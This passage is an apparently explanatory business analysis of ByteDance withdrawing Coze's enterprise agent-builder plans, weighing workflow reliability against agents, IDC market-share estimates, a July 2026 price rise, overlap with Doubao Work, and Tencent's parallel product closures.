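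Li's example is checking revenue figures. Suppose a company's sales system shows 12.4 million yuan for October and its accounts show 12.1 million. A fixed workflow fetches both figures, calculates the difference and follows its designer's rule for a mismatch, such as comparing the totals for each region and then sending an alert. If the designer did not foresee the cause, the workflow can report that 300,000 yuan is unexplained but can't investigate further.

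An agent can choose its next step after seeing the mismatch. It might open the list of invoices, notice that two add up to 300,000 yuan, and find that the sales team counted them in October while the accountants counted them in November. This could save an employee an hour without anyone having to predict the problem. For a one-time check, building a workflow would probably take longer than doing the job.

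The same freedom creates a risk. Two invoices might add up to 300,000 yuan by coincidence when the real cause is a refund that someone entered twice. An agent that stops at the first plausible explanation would give a convincing wrong answer, whereas the workflow would have left the question open. The agent might also investigate differently in November. An auditor reviewing the year's accounts wants to know that the company made the same check every month, with the same limit for an acceptable difference. A log would help the auditor see what the agent did, but it could not guarantee what the agent would do next time.

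Better models give fewer wrong answers, but they don't remove the need for a consistent procedure, and being able to inspect each step is useful however good the model is. In Li's account of Coze's early appeal, a user whose daily news briefing missed an important story could check the result of each step to see whether the search had failed to find it, the filter had removed it or the model had left it out.

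Companies can also have fixed steps without drawing them by hand. Once someone has approved the code that Coze Programming writes to compare two figures, it will compare them the same way every time. Stronger models therefore threaten the canvas, where users draw workflows, much more than the workflows themselves. The market research firm IDC (2026) advises makers of agent platforms to let users create both agents and workflows by describing them. For the revenue check, it may be sensible to have fixed code compare the totals, an agent investigate any difference, and an accountant approve the explanation.

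An employee in a large Chinese company's office-agent business told Jiemian that agents such as WorkBuddy and Doubao Work had replaced agent builders for most users. The employee has an obvious interest in saying so, but also thought large companies would still need an open development platform if they had complicated procedures, wanted to run the software on their own machines or had to connect it closely to their other systems. IDC found that companies buying such platforms had become interested in testing, monitoring, access rights and audit records, as well as in how easily they could build an agent.

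### Was the business too small?

A simpler explanation, from Phoenix Technology, is that Coze led a market too small to support it. IDC estimates that Chinese companies earned about 250 million yuan in 2025 from agent-building platforms that customers use over the internet. Coze had the largest share, 19.3%, ahead of Baidu's cloud business with 13.9% and Tencent's with 12.6%. Coze's revenue was therefore about 48 million yuan (0.193 × 250 million), or roughly $7 million.

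This is very little for ByteDance, whose Doubao Work business subscriptions were worth more than 2 billion yuan a year by November 2026, over 40 times as much. It is also little for the size of Coze's audience. Li cites an estimate of 4.58 million monthly users in June 2025, so Coze earned about 10 yuan per monthly user over the year.

The estimate, though, comes from a rounded market total and a market share, not from ByteDance's accounts. It also covers all of Coze's platform revenue, so the enterprise plans alone may have earned less. IDC leaves out fees for running models and for helping customers set up the software. The model fees may matter, because every Coze agent that runs on a Doubao model can bring in money for Volcano Engine. A platform could lose money on subscriptions and still be worth keeping for the model use it creates.

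According to IDC, most of these platforms were free or subsidised in the first half of 2025, and some began to charge properly only in the second half. If Coze earned nearly all of its 48 million yuan after June, it was earning almost 100 million yuan a year. That would still be small beside Doubao Work, but it would suggest a young business rather than one that had reached its limit. The figures don't support Phoenix Technology's claim that Coze could not support itself, because nobody outside ByteDance knows what Coze cost to run.

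#### Software on the customer's own machines

Companies spent seven times as much on agent builders they could install on their own systems. ByteDance also led this market, with a separate Volcano Engine product called HiAgent.

| 2025 | Used over the internet | Installed on customers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Market, according to IDC | About 250 million yuan | 1.75 billion yuan |
| ByteDance's product | Coze | HiAgent |
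| ByteDance's share | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Revenue implied by that share | About 48 million yuan | About 312 million yuan |
| Tencent Cloud's share | 12.6% | 8.8% |

HiAgent thus earned about six and a half times as much as Coze from a similar share. According to Phoenix Technology, such sales are usually individual projects worth several million yuan, and the supplier adapts each one to the customer. They take more work than a standard subscription, but a bank or hospital may pay a lot to keep its data in its own building and have the software follow its own procedures.

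These sales are the best evidence that agent builders can be a business. They don't yet refute Li's argument about stronger models, because they date from 2025, and Liang Rubo has said agents became usable only at the end of that year. If HiAgent's sales hold up in 2026 and 2027, when customers can choose good general agents instead, the argument will look much weaker.

#### The price rise in July

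ByteDance was still trying to earn more from Coze's enterprise plans three months before it withdrew them. In July 2026 it raised the price of Enterprise Standard from 498 to 980 yuan a month. The plan now included five seats instead of two, project spaces, and the ability to use several agents together.

The minimum bill almost doubled, but the price per seat fell from 249 to 196 yuan. A company with five users got a better deal, while a company with two had to pay for three seats it did not need. ByteDance said at the time that the new functions would raise its service and maintenance costs.

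Li argues that Coze was awkwardly placed between two kinds of customer. People with simple jobs could use a general assistant at little or no cost, and companies with demanding ones could try an idea on Coze and then build their own system from open-source software. This is plausible, but Li also concludes that companies were unwilling to keep paying, even though ByteDance has not published Coze's renewal rate. The price rise could equally mean that demand was strong enough for ByteDance to charge more.

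### Overlap with Doubao Work

Neither explanation accounts for the timing. In July, ByteDance knew how much Coze earned, and agents could already do many jobs without a workflow, yet the company was adding functions to the enterprise plans. By the end of October, it had moved Coze's team into the Doubao group and was selling Doubao Work to companies.

A person familiar with the matter told Jiemian that ByteDance now treated Doubao Work as its central AI product, and that the enterprise plans overlapped with it in functions and customers. This is the most direct evidence of ByteDance's reasons, although it comes from one unnamed source. TMTPost's columnist adds that a company choosing between the two might put off buying either. Coze's low revenue would have made it easy to choose Doubao Work over Coze.

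### Tencent's closures

Tencent closed two products during the same months. These and Coze were quite different products, though the Chinese press often treats their closures as a single trend. QClaw let people control their computer from a phone. Tencent opened it to the public on 20 March 2026, announced its closure 188 days later and will shut it down on 24 December. Users can move their settings, memories, conversations and their agent's personality to WorkBuddy. QClaw was not mainly a tool for building agents, so its closure is weak evidence about low-code workflows. It is much better evidence that Tencent, too, was combining overlapping office agents.

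Yuanqi was closer to Coze. Tencent launched it in May 2024 so that people could assemble a chatbot from plug-ins and a collection of documents, often to answer readers of a WeChat account. When Tencent closed Yuanqi, it kept another agent builder, ADP. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, had described Yuanqi as a product for individuals and small developers and ADP as the one for companies.

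ByteDance has done nearly the reverse of what Tencent did, keeping Coze's personal plans and withdrawing the enterprise ones, though it still sells HiAgent to companies. These choices are easier to explain by each company's other products. Tencent already had a builder for companies, and ByteDance had both HiAgent and Doubao Work. If agent builders had simply become obsolete, the two companies would have had no reason to keep such different parts of the business.

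Phoenix Technology also lists the closure of agents that ordinary users had created inside Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen, but attributes it mainly to regulation. Chinese rules for AI services that imitate human relationships took effect on 15 July and addressed emotional dependence, and the companies removed the feature rather than work out what remained legal. These closures therefore aren't good evidence about demand for business tools.

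### Agent builders that remain

Some agent builders are becoming features of larger products. A Baidu employee told Jiemian that Miaoda (秒哒), Baidu's no-code app builder, would continue as a skill in the company's office agent. OpenAI also announced the end of its visual Agent Builder soon after launching it, according to TMTPost. Building tools inside an office agent may be better for an employee who needs a simple tool once a month, because the agent is already open and can use the documents the tool needs.

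Independent companies have more reason to keep an agent builder separate, since they have no Doubao or WeChat to attach it to. Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, raised $30 million in 2026. It sells subscriptions to medium-sized and large companies that want to install the software on their own systems and control how it runs. The investment shows that some investors expect this market to last, but not that Dify is profitable. Dify's customers have some protection that Coze's enterprise customers lack, because software on their own machines keeps working when the supplier changes its plans.
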